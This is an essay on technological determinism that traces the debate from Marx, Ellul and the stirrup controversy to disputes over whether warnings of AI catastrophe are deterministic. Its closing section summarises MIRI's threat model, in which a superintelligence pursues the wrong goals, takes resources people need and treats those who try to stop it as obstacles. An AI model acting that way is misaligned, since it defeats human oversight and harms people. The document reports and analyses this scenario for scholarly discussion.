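# Technological determinism and the claim that AI will shape society

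## What technological determinism is and how it became an accusation

Technological determinism is the family of views that stress the autonomy of technological change, the power of technology to shape society, or both. Historians and sociologists have argued over it for about a century, usually using examples such as the steam engine, the printing press and television. More recently, the argument has extended to artificial intelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, proposes treating AI as a general-purpose tool like electricity. The paper says this view means rejecting technological determinism, "especially the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future."

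That sentence ties an old dispute about whether inventions push societies in directions nobody chose to a new one about whether an AI system can itself act, in the sense of pursuing goals over many steps with little human direction. The old dispute concerned inventions such as the steam engine, which nobody thought had plans. Narayanan and Kapoor classify the belief that an AI system might have plans as technological determinism too. This raises the questions of whether people who warn that AI could bring disaster are repeating a mistake that historians have accused one another of since the 1960s, and whether denying that AI is an agent would answer the warning.

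In the AI debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of it incoherent. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

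### Early versions of the idea

Commentators who call Karl Marx a technological determinist most often cite his claim in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the windmill (the hand-mill, in the usual translation) gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. In *Technological or Media Determinism*, Daniel Chandler (1995) calls such quotations isolated and notes that several of Marx's defenders deny that he was a technological determinist.

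The term "technological determinism" apparently comes from the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929). Eric Schatzberg found in *Technik Comes to America* (2006), a history of the word "technology", that most scholars who took up Veblen's concept of technology missed its subtleties. In the late 1920s, for example, the historian Charles Beard tied technology firmly to the idea of progress. The American critic Lewis Mumford, in *Technics and Civilization* (1934), gave the mechanical clock a larger role than the steam engine in the making of modern industry. He also complained that people who equate technology with tools and machines mistake a part for the whole.

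The French sociologist Jacques Ellul went further than any of them. In *The Technological Society*, published in English in 1964, he used "technique" to mean every rational method for getting the most efficient result in any field of human activity. Machinery was only one example. He claimed that technique had become autonomous, obeyed its own laws, and reduced the human being to a slug in a slot machine. The American economist Robert Heilbroner took a milder position in a 1967 essay, giving a qualified yes to the question of whether machines make history. He argued that inventions tend to come in a certain order and that a society's machines limit how it can organise work.

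Ellul's declaration is an autonomy claim, that technology develops along much the same course whatever people decide. Marx's line makes a shaping claim instead: a technology, once in use, has large social effects, some of them unintended. A person can hold either claim without the other. The best-known quarrel among historians over determinism concerned the stirrup and was mainly about shaping.

### The stirrup

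In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr. tried to explain the origins of feudalism, the arrangement in which a lord granted land to a follower in return for military service and an oath of loyalty. The German scholar Heinrich Brunner had argued in the nineteenth century that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel, under attack from Muslim forces out of Spain, urgently needed cavalry and seized church land to support it. White accepted nearly all of Brunner's argument "save its keystone" (quoted in John Sloan's *The Stirrup Controversy*, 1994), the claim that the Muslim threat caused the sudden demand for horsemen. White thought the stirrup explained that demand, because archaeological evidence dated its arrival among the Franks to about the right time.

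Jessica Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy* summarizes White's argument. Stirrups brace a rider, so he can strike with a lance much harder. Charles Martel realized this in the 730s, before his contemporaries, and moved his army from foot to horse. Warhorses need pasture and mounted warriors need time to train, so he gave his fighters land. Over the next two generations, his successors spread this arrangement across much of Europe. White concluded that few inventions had had "so catalytic an influence on history".

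Within a year, Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the book in a review in *Past & Present* titled "Technical Determinism: The Stirrup and the Plough". Hilton reviewed White's chapter on farming and Sawyer the one on cavalry. Sawyer's most serious objection was logical and would hold even if White had every date right. The stirrup, he wrote, "made new methods possible, not inevitable", so it could not by itself explain the changes that followed.

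The evidence also failed to support White's dates. In 1970 the historians Donald Bullough and Bernard Bachrach published long studies of the written sources which, in Hemming's judgement, largely demolished the support for his theory. The Anglo-Saxons were another counterexample, since they knew of stirrups and still fought the Normans on foot at Hastings in 1066. According to Sloan, heavily armoured cavalry fought effectively without stirrups long before 700, and outside France armoured cavalry continued to use stirrups after 700 without feudalism to support it.

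Experimenters then tested the mechanics. Peter Connolly, an expert on the Roman army, reconstructed a four-horned Roman saddle from archaeological finds. Ann Hyland, a historian and horsewoman, tried one on her own horse, and together they showed that a rider can thrust with a heavy lance and stay on without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured how hard a mounted lancer could strike. Stirrups added less than 30 percent to the blow, while the war saddles and lance rests of the fifteenth century doubled the energy that reached the target. By White's reasoning, the later equipment should have caused a bigger social revolution than the stirrup did, but no one credits it with causing one.

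So White was wrong about the Franks, but whether he was a determinist is harder to settle. In the same chapter he remarked that a new device "merely opens a door" and compels nobody to go through it. He thought that what a society makes of an invention depends quite as much on the state of that society and the imagination of its leaders as on the invention itself. His example was the Anglo-Saxons, who had the stirrup but failed to see what it was for. Sawyer made a very similar point against him a year later. But White did in places write of things happening "inevitably", and the chapter's closing flourish about the stirrup and the new aristocracy could lead a reader to overlook his qualifications. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016), the historian Alex Roland reexamined the case in 2003 and concluded that White's critics had largely misread the passages they objected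 to and had missed the qualifications.

White's later work fits Roland's reading. His 1973 presidential address to the American Historical Association, published as *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (White 1974), uses the cannon as an example. The first European cannon were expensive, slow and inaccurate. Any sensible adviser in 1326 would have told a prince to keep using the trebuchet, a counterweighted stone-thrower that could hit the same spot on a wall repeatedly. Yet Europe had nearly abandoned the trebuchet by the end of that century. White guessed that princes liked the cannon's roar and flash, and that owning something so extravagant raised their standing. Gunners and founders made cannon as effective as the trebuchet only decades later. A strict determinist would reject this explanation because it relies on the princes' vanity.

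In the same address, White distanced himself from Ellul, saying that technology seemed to be Ellul's "new name for Antichrist". He still believed that inventions have large effects. His best example is the chimney, which let lords and ladies heat private rooms and leave the great hall where they had eaten and slept alongside their servants. This increased both privacy and snobbery between the ranks. White doubted that anyone could have judged the harms much before the 1370s, when the poet William Langland complained of them, and by then the change could not be undone. So in 1973 White made a strong claim that technology shapes society, but nothing like Ellul's claim that technology is autonomous.

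### The bicycle and the constructivist turn

According to the commentary in the University of Oxford's *9. Stirrups*, the argument spread beyond the medieval stirrup to technological determinism as a kind of historical explanation. In the 1980s a group of sociologists offered a rival kind, social constructivism, which explains technologies by the groups, interests and meanings that formed them. Its standard example is the bicycle, from a 1984 article by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker.

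Pinch and Bijker questioned the familiar story of the bicycle's steady improvement, in which the modern low-wheeled machine replaced the crude high-wheeler of the 1870s because it was better. They asked who thought it better, and for what. Athletic young men liked sitting above the high-wheeler's enormous front wheel, partly because the danger of pitching over it gave them a chance to show off. For older men, and for women, whose long skirts made it nearly impossible to ride, the same bicycle was unsafe. Pinch and Bijker used the term interpretive flexibility to mean that different groups see different machines in one object, and so different problems for a designer to solve. Builders responded with many competing designs, including tricycles, high-wheelers with the large wheel at the back, and early low-wheeled models.

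The study's most telling example is the air-filled tyre, which John Boyd Dunlop introduced in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem, and many other people thought the fat tyre ugly. Spectators laughed when it first appeared on a racing track, but stopped when they saw how fast it went. Its speed won over the racers, although Dunlop had been trying to solve a different problem. Pinch and Bijker call this settling of an argument "closure", and they date the whole development of the modern safety bicycle to the nineteen years from 1879 to 1898. Their method was to explain failed and successful designs in the same way, so historians have to explain why a machine "works" and cannot use the fact that it works to explain its success.

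The bicycle is good evidence against the autonomy claim, up to a point. Designers had several viable options for two decades, and what riders wanted helped decide among them. But the tyre was in fact faster, however any group interpreted it. The history of one product over nineteen years also reveals little about longer periods, or about whether some light two-wheeled vehicle would have appeared by 1900 anyway. The study has little bearing on the shaping claim, because Pinch and Bijker were explaining how the bicycle got its form and left its later effects on towns, courtship and women's dress to others.

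### A term of abuse

By the mid-1990s, the new approach had changed how academics used the term "technological determinism". Chandler warned students in 1995 that "deterministic" tends to be a negative word for social scientists, and that sociologists in particular often use it as a term of abuse. In a talk that USC Annenberg reported, the communication scholar John Durham Peters said that calling someone a technological determinist gets the reaction you would expect if you said the person "enjoys strangling cute puppies", and that further discussion then seems unnecessary. Peters's essay *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong* calls the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan the world's most famous technological determinist.

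In his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*, published in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls "technological determinism" predominantly a critic's term. For his literature review, he searched Google Scholar for the phrase in three leading journals on technology and society and took the 20 highest-ranked results from each. All three journals serve one field, so his judgement is best read as a description of how that field uses the phrase, not as evidence about whether determinists are right. Dafoe himself proposes keeping the phrase for claims that put more weight on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society.

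The hostility is political as well as scholarly. Taylor Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, argues that people who believe technology follows its own course stop trying to steer it, which benefits those who do steer it. For example, in the middle of the twentieth century, American officials and companies described "agribusiness" as the next stage of agriculture, brought about by consumers and machines. This helped them justify government efforts to make farms larger and more industrial, so a change that looked technologically necessary was in good part the result of policy. If Dotson is right, the autonomy claim can do harm merely by being widely believed, even if it is false, which helps explain why critics treat it as worse than an error.

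It is less clear which scholars ever held the strict form of the belief, that technology drives social change in predictable, law-like ways. Dotson doubts that such determinists exist outside the popular media. Heilbroner, whom some have suspected of being one, accepted the phrase "machines make history" only if readers kept in mind the social and economic meaning of "history". Ellul, and after him the American political theorist Langdon Winner, did describe technology as running on its own. In Dotson's reading, though, they blamed this on societies that leave decisions to experts, firms and markets and ask only whether a thing is efficient or profitable. Dotson concedes that Ellul's account includes too few social causes. He also thinks that constructivists, who like to say they finally disproved determinism, spent decades refuting a theory few of their colleagues held, while the popular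 belief in unstoppable technology remained largely unchanged.

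## Separate claims that share the name

Several theories go by the name "technological determinism", which is partly why scholars could spend decades refuting one that few of their colleagues held. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of forecasts about AI, defines the strong version in a typical way, as the view that technological development follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. This definition combines the autonomy claim with the shaping claim, and neither alone implies that people are helpless.

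### Four claims

The autonomy claim is that technology takes much the same course whatever people decide. It allows people to influence the details. Someone who holds it can accept that riders' tastes settled the size of a bicycle's wheels and still think some light two-wheeler was bound to appear. The shaping claim concerns only the effects a technology has once people use it.

To claim inevitability is to say that a particular result, such as a socialist revolution, mass unemployment or human extinction, will happen. Fatalism is the belief that no available choice would change the outcome, so trying is pointless. Philosophers often use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002) defines it as the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we actually do, a view some have tried to prove from the laws of logic or the nature of God. The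 narrower sense suits disputes about technology better, because a critic who calls someone fatalistic about AI usually means that the person has given up on influencing it.

Inevitability and fatalism are easy to confuse, and an ancient puzzle called the "idle argument" helps to separate them. In a modern version, a soldier reasons that he will die today if he is fated to and survive if he is not, so there is no point in taking cover. The Blog of the APA's *david foster wallace and the challenge of fatalism* (2019) gives the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus's reply: taking precautions may save you, and if it does, you were fated to take them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar point about Marx, in a footnote that Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes. Cohen wrote that so far as the socialist revolution is inevitable, it is inevitable because of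 what rational people are bound to do, not in spite of what they do. Such a revolution would not happen if all the revolutionaries stayed at home because they thought it was coming anyway.

Fatalism does not require inevitability either. Suppose an astronomer thinks that an asteroid has a one in ten chance of hitting the Earth and that no rocket could divert it. She expects it to miss, but she is still a fatalist about it because she thinks the probability stays the same whatever anyone does. She would be no more fatalistic if the probability were nine in ten.

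The autonomy and shaping claims are independent, so someone can believe that nuclear weapons transformed war and also that nobody would have had them in 1945 without an enormous, deliberate government project. An invention could also be inevitable but change very little. Even someone who accepts both claims doesn't have to think any particular outcome is inevitable, because a technology can have large effects that differ from one society to the next. An argument from technology to fatalism therefore needs two strong premises: that the technology will arrive under every policy open to us, and that it will then lead to the same result under all of them.

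### How scholars have divided the subject

Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, separated questions about the origin of machines from questions about their effects. On origins, he thought technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance", from the hand-mill to the steam-mill to the hydroelectric plant to nuclear power. Each stage depends on the knowledge and skill of the one before. For instance, James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder, and a steam industry was impossible until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

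If technologies develop in a fixed order, a society can't have nuclear power before electricity, but a society with electricity may never develop nuclear power. Heilbroner accepted that societies influence which technologies they pursue. For example, manufacturing with interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England, for lack of government interest or market demand, and then flourished in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive.

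Heilbroner made a strong claim about technology's effects on work. He argued that the steam-mill required semiskilled workers who came to a factory and kept to its timetable, with managers over them. He was much more careful about politics, because the Soviet Union called itself socialist while using much the same machinery as old-fashioned capitalism. He suggested that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial manager. Heilbroner called this position "soft determinism," a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James.

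The historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx built on that phrase in their 1994 edited collection, *Does Technology Drive History?* Their introduction distinguishes hard determinists, who attribute the power to cause change to technology itself, from soft determinists, who place technology within a social, economic, political and cultural context, according to the course notes *Technological Determinism (MSTU 4020; Week 2)*. In *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, the communication scholars Paragas and Lin (2016) quote a later version by David Gunkel, in which hard determinism makes technology "the sufficient or necessary condition for social change".

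Gunkel's version lets a technology be either sufficient or necessary for a social change, and these conditions are very different. If the stirrup were sufficient for feudalism, feudalism would follow wherever the stirrup went, but the Anglo-Saxons had the stirrup without feudalism. If the stirrup were only necessary, a people could have avoided feudalism by refusing the stirrup. That would give them a good deal of power over the outcome, so "hard" is an odd name for the theory. Hard and soft determinism are both versions of the shaping claim. They differ over how much of a social change to credit to the machine, and neither addresses whether anyone could have chosen not to build it.

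Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who contributed to the same volume, wanted to retire the word. According to The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the book, Bimber identified three accounts that go under the name. On the normative account, technology seems to run itself because people have come to judge it only by efficiency. On the nomological (law-like) account, technology produces social effects according to laws. On the unintended-consequences account, inventions have results nobody planned.

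Bimber argued that only the nomological account is both technological and deterministic. The normative account places the cause in a society's standards, which belong to its people rather than to technology. The unintended consequences account relies on surprises, which are evidence that events are hard to predict but a poor reason to call them determined. He then took Marx as a test case and concluded that any theory of history strict enough to count as nomological would be implausible. The claim that inventions have large, unplanned effects remains as plausible as before, even if it should not be called technological determinism.

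Dafoe, who would keep the word, distinguishes several kinds of determinism. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he began with "technological politics", the idea that people pursue political aims through design. The planners of Paris laid out straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly. Robert Moses allegedly built bridges in New York too low for buses, to keep people without cars, many of them Black, away from the beach. In both cases the object shapes behaviour for decades because somebody intended it to, so technological politics holds that technology shapes society without claiming that technology is autonomous.

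In the historian Thomas Hughes's concept of "technological momentum", technologies gain autonomy gradually. For example, Americans built spread-out cities around the car, and such cities are very hard to convert to walking. Hughes thought that social constructivism best explains young systems and determinism best explains mature ones. If he was right, the claim that a technology is autonomous can be false early on and nearly true fifty years later.

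Dafoe's list also includes unintended consequences, which he illustrates with Langdon Winner's image of a society adrift on a sea of them. In such a society, people have poor control over events, but machines don't control events either. The long trends that Dafoe most wants to explain come closest to the autonomy claim. The number of transistors on a chip has grown so steadily that engineers could forecast it years ahead, and the economies of Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths within about a decade of the Second World War. Dafoe suspects that historians exaggerate how far early choices lock in one technology over another, since some options were much more practical.

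### Close-up and long-range history

Trends like these rarely appear in studies of single inventions. In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa reviewed about ten years of writing on technology and found no consensus on determinism. Philosophers of technology were the most enthusiastic about it. Business historians credited technology with shaping the modern company, while labour historians described workers who altered or rejected the machines that managers brought in, or limited their effects. Misa's main finding was that, across disciplines, scholars who took a large-scale view gave machines a causal role in history, while those who studied events up close did not.

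A historian who follows one firm for two years finds engineers arguing, managers overruling them and money running out, and any of it could have gone differently. These details disappear in a history covering two centuries, leaving only the overall trend. Misa recommended working at an intermediate level, on institutions that stand between the firm and the market or between the individual and the state.

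Dafoe thinks both groups can be right. Some constructivists concluded that the large-scale scholars attributed agency to machines because they were too far from the evidence. Dafoe replies with an analogy in which one group of scientists shows that wind makes ripples, and another shows that thrown rocks make waves. A third person has travelled the world and noticed that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. She cannot explain how the Moon would pull on water, and close study of ripples will never reveal it, but the pattern is real. Dafoe proposes competition between societies as the missing mechanism behind large-scale patterns in history.

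The story makes a fair point about method, but history offers far fewer cases to study than tides do. Tides rise and fall every day on thousands of coasts, while historians have only a few industrial revolutions to compare, and the later ones copied the earlier. Misa's finding is also about what scholars conclude, and people who already believe that machines drive history may be drawn to the longer view. Still, his finding is a good reason to ask what scale a claim about AI refers to. Staff at one company can decide how its chatbot answers a medical question, but they may not be able to decide whether computers in general will be better than doctors at diagnosis by the end of the century.

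### Putting numbers on the difference

A simple formula shows how the four claims bear on disaster. Let P stand for probability, and consider some powerful AI system that nobody has built yet:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built)

This counts only catastrophes that the system itself would cause, not other dangers such as nuclear war. Both probabilities on the right can change with policy. Determinism about development means that P(built) hardly varies across the policies open to us. The pessimistic form of a strong shaping claim means that P(catastrophe if built) is high. The numbers below are invented.

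| Situation | P(built) | P(catastrophe if built) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A policy makes building much less likely | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Building is as likely as before, but builders take far more care | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A weak ban leaves the work to careless builders | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

If the chance of catastrophe once the system exists is 0.5, a policy that cuts P(built) from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the risk from 0.45 to 0.15. So a person can hold a strong shaping claim and still think that choices matter a great deal. A stronger shaping claim makes the choice matter more. If the chance of catastrophe once the system exists were 0.9, the same policy would cut the risk by 0.54. If it were 0.01, the policy would cut the risk by only 0.006, and few people would pursue it.

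The row about careful builders addresses the common inference that people are helpless if technology develops autonomously. STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019) quotes Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology, who objects that determinism "leaves no space for human choice or intervention". She reasons that if technologies develop outside social interests, workers and citizens have very few options about their use and effects. This is often true politically, because people with no say in making a machine tend to get little say in how others use it, but it does not follow logically. In the table, P(built) stays at 0.9 and the risk still falls by four-fifths. Fatalism about the catastrophe would be justified only if no policy could change the product of the two probabilities.

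The weak ban makes the system less likely to be built but raises the risk, because the people who carry on are more reckless than those who stopped. Showing that policy can change P(built) is therefore not enough to show that a particular policy would help.

### Whose choices, and by when

"The policies open to us" depends on who "us" is. Suppose that P(built) would fall from 0.9 to 0.89 if one company gave up building advanced AI while its rivals carried on, but to 0.3 under an agreement among all the countries able to make advanced chips. "It will happen whatever we do" is then almost true when the company's directors say it, but badly wrong when those countries' governments do. An engineer who says that someone else would do her job if she resigned may be right, but it doesn't follow that nobody could stop advanced AI from being built.

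P(built) also needs a date, because a policy might delay the system without preventing it. For example, it might lower the chance that anyone builds the system by 2040 from 0.9 to 0.3, but leave the chance that someone builds it by 2100 at 0.95. If the chance of catastrophe once the system is built stays at 0.5, the risk over the century is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, with or without the policy. If people use the extra decades to lower that chance to 0.2, the risk falls to 0.19. Even without that reduction, delay has some value for anyone who lives out their life before 2100.

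Dafoe's main historical case is a delay of this kind. Japan had firearms at the start of the Tokugawa period, and in his telling the government brought the gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the skill. This lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan was modernising rapidly. Dafoe takes the episode as support for determinism, because Japan could choose only while Western powers left it alone. That is a fair reading over three centuries, though the choice did hold for the roughly eight generations who lived in between.

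### Sorting sentences about AI

With these distinctions, many familiar statements turn out to claim less than they appear to, or something different.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the name "transformationalists" for people who believe, roughly, that continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society. Despite the word "inevitably", this is purely a shaping claim. It concerns what follows if development continues, so a person who believes it can still campaign to stop development. It also leaves open whether the effect will be good or bad. Nor does it specify whether the effect will come within five years or a hundred, and Fisher and Severini identify the time frame as one of the questions that divide transformationalists from sceptics.

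William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" at one of the US Senate hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses. This is an autonomy claim, applied to the Senate's choices. Dally's evidence was that AI algorithms are widely published. That is a good reason to think no law could recall existing methods, but a weaker reason to think no law could affect systems that nobody has trained yet, because those also need chips, electricity and a lot of money. At the same hearings, Senator Richard Blumenthal used the idea that AI is inevitable to argue that attempts to pause it are unfeasible. This is fatalism about pausing, and it depends on the stronger claim that no law could affect future systems.

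Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that a recent advance in AI may turn out to be "the most consequential fact about all of history so far". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) treats this wording as a way of presenting artificial general intelligence as inevitable, because a fact, unlike a decision or an investment, has nobody behind it. That is a reasonable observation about tone, but the sentence itself makes a hedged claim that AI will shape society. Altman's essay also describes the road ahead as "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people could decline a future that depends on human will.

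In October 2025, the American senator Bernie Sanders released a video titled "AI could wipe out the working class", which Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses. The word "could" makes the title a claim about a possible effect rather than a prediction. Whether that effect occurs depends on the choices employers and legislators make over the coming years. Sanders presumably thinks that legislators can still act on his warning.

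Dafoe himself speaks of a "seeming inevitability to the time window" in which certain AI breakthroughs happen. Researchers had the basic ideas behind neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to use them, and once it was, any doctoral student could have made the discovery. This is an autonomy claim about the timing of discoveries by researchers as a group over decades. No single researcher could have changed that timing much. The claim takes the falling price of computing as given, though chipmakers, investors and governments all contributed to the fall.

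Critics sometimes apply one label to all of these. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds determinism in three camps that agree on almost nothing: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could kill everyone; the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who expects technology and free markets to make people flourish; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised people. DAIR's supposed determinism is the view that existing institutions and funding steer AI toward reinforcing hierarchies unless people dismantle them. On that view, society shapes the technology, which is close to what social constructivists argue.

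### Thinking in probabilities

Other slogans do predict a single outcome with certainty. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, the technology scholar danah boyd (2024) gives examples, such as the claims that large language models will destroy journalism, democracy and society, and that cancer will be solved because of AI. She defines determinism as "if x, then y", meaning that doing x makes y inevitable, and finds as much of it among critics of technology as among its promoters. In a later interview, *A Sociology of Dragons*, boyd and Doyuran (2025) discuss how academics, too, have come to accept that AI is inevitable.

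She proposes thinking in probabilities instead. She also rejects the opposite extreme, that any future is possible, because some futures are more likely than others. A new technology makes some futures easier to reach and others harder. A bridge between two large cities changes more than a bridge to nowhere, and chemotherapy improves some patients' prospects much more than others'. She would like institutions to follow AI's effects as a good doctor follows a patient, and complains that few are set up to do it. The doctor weighs the likely results for that particular patient, chooses a treatment, watches what happens and adjusts.

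The doctor is a better model than probability alone, because the astronomer with the asteroid also thinks in probabilities and is still a fatalist. The doctor has something to decide because the patient's chances with the treatment can be compared with the chances without it. The formula compares policies in the same way. Doctors can usually draw on the records of many earlier patients, but no such records exist for an AI system that nobody has built, so any number put into the formula is somebody's judgement.

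Her argument also has a political side. On the podcast AI for All Tomorrows, she connects talk of inevitability to the bicycle. While people still disagree about what a technology is for, they can push it in different directions. A company that convinces the public that the future of AI is already clear can end that disagreement on its own terms. This is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts from people who are selling something, but it does not make the forecasts false.

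Her definition also counts a quite different kind of sentence as deterministic. "If we build this system, it will kill us" has the form "if x, then y", but it gives anyone who believes it an excellent reason not to build the system.

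## Why critics call existential-risk arguments deterministic

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, warns that superintelligence would kill everyone and argues that nobody should build it. Critics nevertheless accuse people who give such warnings of technological determinism. They say the warnings treat advanced AI as inevitable and leave out the firms, governments and publics whose decisions would produce it. They add that treating AI this way narrows the choice of policies and excuses the people who build it.

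### Who makes which complaint

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev write that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark treat AGI as an unavoidable milestone that may end in catastrophe. The artist and researcher Dejan Grba reaches a similar conclusion by looking at policy in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He says that scholars of existential risk favor steering research toward protective technologies but dismiss stopping or giving up a dangerous technology as infeasible or impossible.

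Grba takes this point from a 2021 critique by the researchers Cremer and Kemp, and the point fitted the field better then than it does now. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with these risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the stereotypes on each side of the quarrel over that letter. In one stereotype, people who work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) think that geopolitics, economics and game theory partly fix the future, beyond any individual's control. Bristow and colleagues reject the stereotypes as caricatures, but they count agency as a real disagreement. Researchers in AI ethics believe developers can do something about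 even hard social problems, while alignment researchers doubt that developers can solve the technical ones. Alignment researchers can have that doubt and still think governments could stop developers.

Grba cites Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* as an example of leaving out the decision-makers. He says Tegmark admits that human goals conflict but never discusses the political, economic and cultural reasons why. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that engineers will hand critical tasks to AI systems they cannot control. Grba argues that institutions already hand such tasks to flawed systems, and that Russell ignores this. Oldenburg and Papyshev add that Bostrom and Tegmark want experts to govern AI, which leaves little room for democratic debate.

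The complaint about excusing the builders is strongest against companies. Grba describes leading AI firms that warn about the dangers of AGI and then argue that only prominent firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to develop it. The warning makes them look conscientious and could protect them from competitors. He thinks that when engineers say they are building something so dangerous, people should first question the engineers' professional ethics and their employers' motives. This is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who both warns and builds, but it doesn't apply to a group that asks governments to shut those firms' projects down.

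### Three manifestos side by side

Oldenburg and Papyshev support their view with a close reading of three texts, which they compare on four dimensions. MIRI's *The Problem* represents people who warn of extinction. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and DAIR's statement of its research philosophy (2022) represents critics of AI's present harms.

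| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments halt development | Abundance without limit | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Safety first; whoever controls superintelligence gains briefly, then everyone loses | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities share in research, and researchers pay them for it |
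| Science and technology | Capable of great progress or extinction; AI takes over research from people | The source of growth and of moral progress | Political; sometimes the right choice is not to build |
| Determinism and agency | Only a worldwide shutdown can prevent disaster | Only free markets and innovation bring prosperity | Inequality deepens unless people reorganise research |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in the accounts of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic", though they add that MIRI sees a narrow window in which governments could act together. Andreessen says he rejects technological determinism, but in their reading he assumes that technology, free markets and human welfare all rise together. They find social rather than technological determinism in DAIR's account.

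The positions they attribute to MIRI and DAIR are conditional. In their summary, all three camps regard the future as fixed if it is "unaltered by their prescribed interventions". By that standard, a doctor is a determinist if she tells a patient that an infection will kill him unless he takes antibiotics, though she would be a fatalist only if she also said that antibiotics don't work.

Oldenburg and Papyshev have a better complaint, which is that each camp accepts only one remedy. They briefly call this "dogmatic". MIRI does rule out most alternatives to a worldwide halt, including regulation by the United States and a few allies, and a well-funded crash programme of safety research. It may be wrong about them, but that would be a different mistake from thinking that no remedy works.

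They also accuse critical scholars of AI of being fatalistic themselves. Citing Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble, they say this school suggests that AI's harms are so deeply embedded in society that governing AI is futile. But in the next sentence they describe the same school as favouring regulation and credit it with influencing the EU's AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation. The accusation also fits DAIR's statement poorly, because the statement is mostly practical. It proposes involving communities in research from the choice of problem to publication, and refusing to build harmful systems even when they are feasible.

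Oldenburg and Papyshev studied only one text per camp, which is thin evidence, and they call their study a snapshot. The texts also have different purposes. DAIR's explains how one institute does research, and Andreessen's is one investor's manifesto. MIRI is more pessimistic than some of its allies. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction without aggressive government action at upward of 90 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has given 10 percent over twenty years as a reasonable figure, and later said he actually thinks the risk is above 50 percent. Oldenburg and Papyshev also assumed from the start that the three camps present AI's future as inevitable, since they set out to investigate how the camps do so.

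These critics use the word "determinism" even more broadly when they discuss law. They find it in the AI Act, because the Act sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and in a 2023 American executive order that used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They concede that they have not traced how any camp's ideas reached lawmakers. On this usage, almost any rule based on a forecast, such as a speed limit outside a school, is deterministic.

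Oldenburg and Papyshev propose that governments learn from experience by recording the harm that AI does, trying out rules on a small scale, revising them, and compensating victims. They anticipate the objection that some disasters leave nobody to revise the rules. They reply that American nuclear regulators updated their rules after Three Mile Island and Fukushima while also modelling long-term risks. But they admit that those regulators had real accidents to learn from, whereas groups like MIRI expect an AI catastrophe to be final, and they leave the question open.

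MIRI's argument depends heavily on its claim that developers will need to solve many problems "on the first critical try", because a superintelligence could prevent anyone from correcting their mistakes. Whether that is true depends on how AI systems will behave and how gradually their abilities will grow. Calling MIRI deterministic does not help to settle either question.

### What the accused texts claim

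MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence would pursue its goals persistently because long, difficult tasks require it. With current methods, developers cannot reliably choose those goals. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would take resources that people need to live, and would treat people who tried to stop it as obstacles. MIRI then says "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert the catastrophe.

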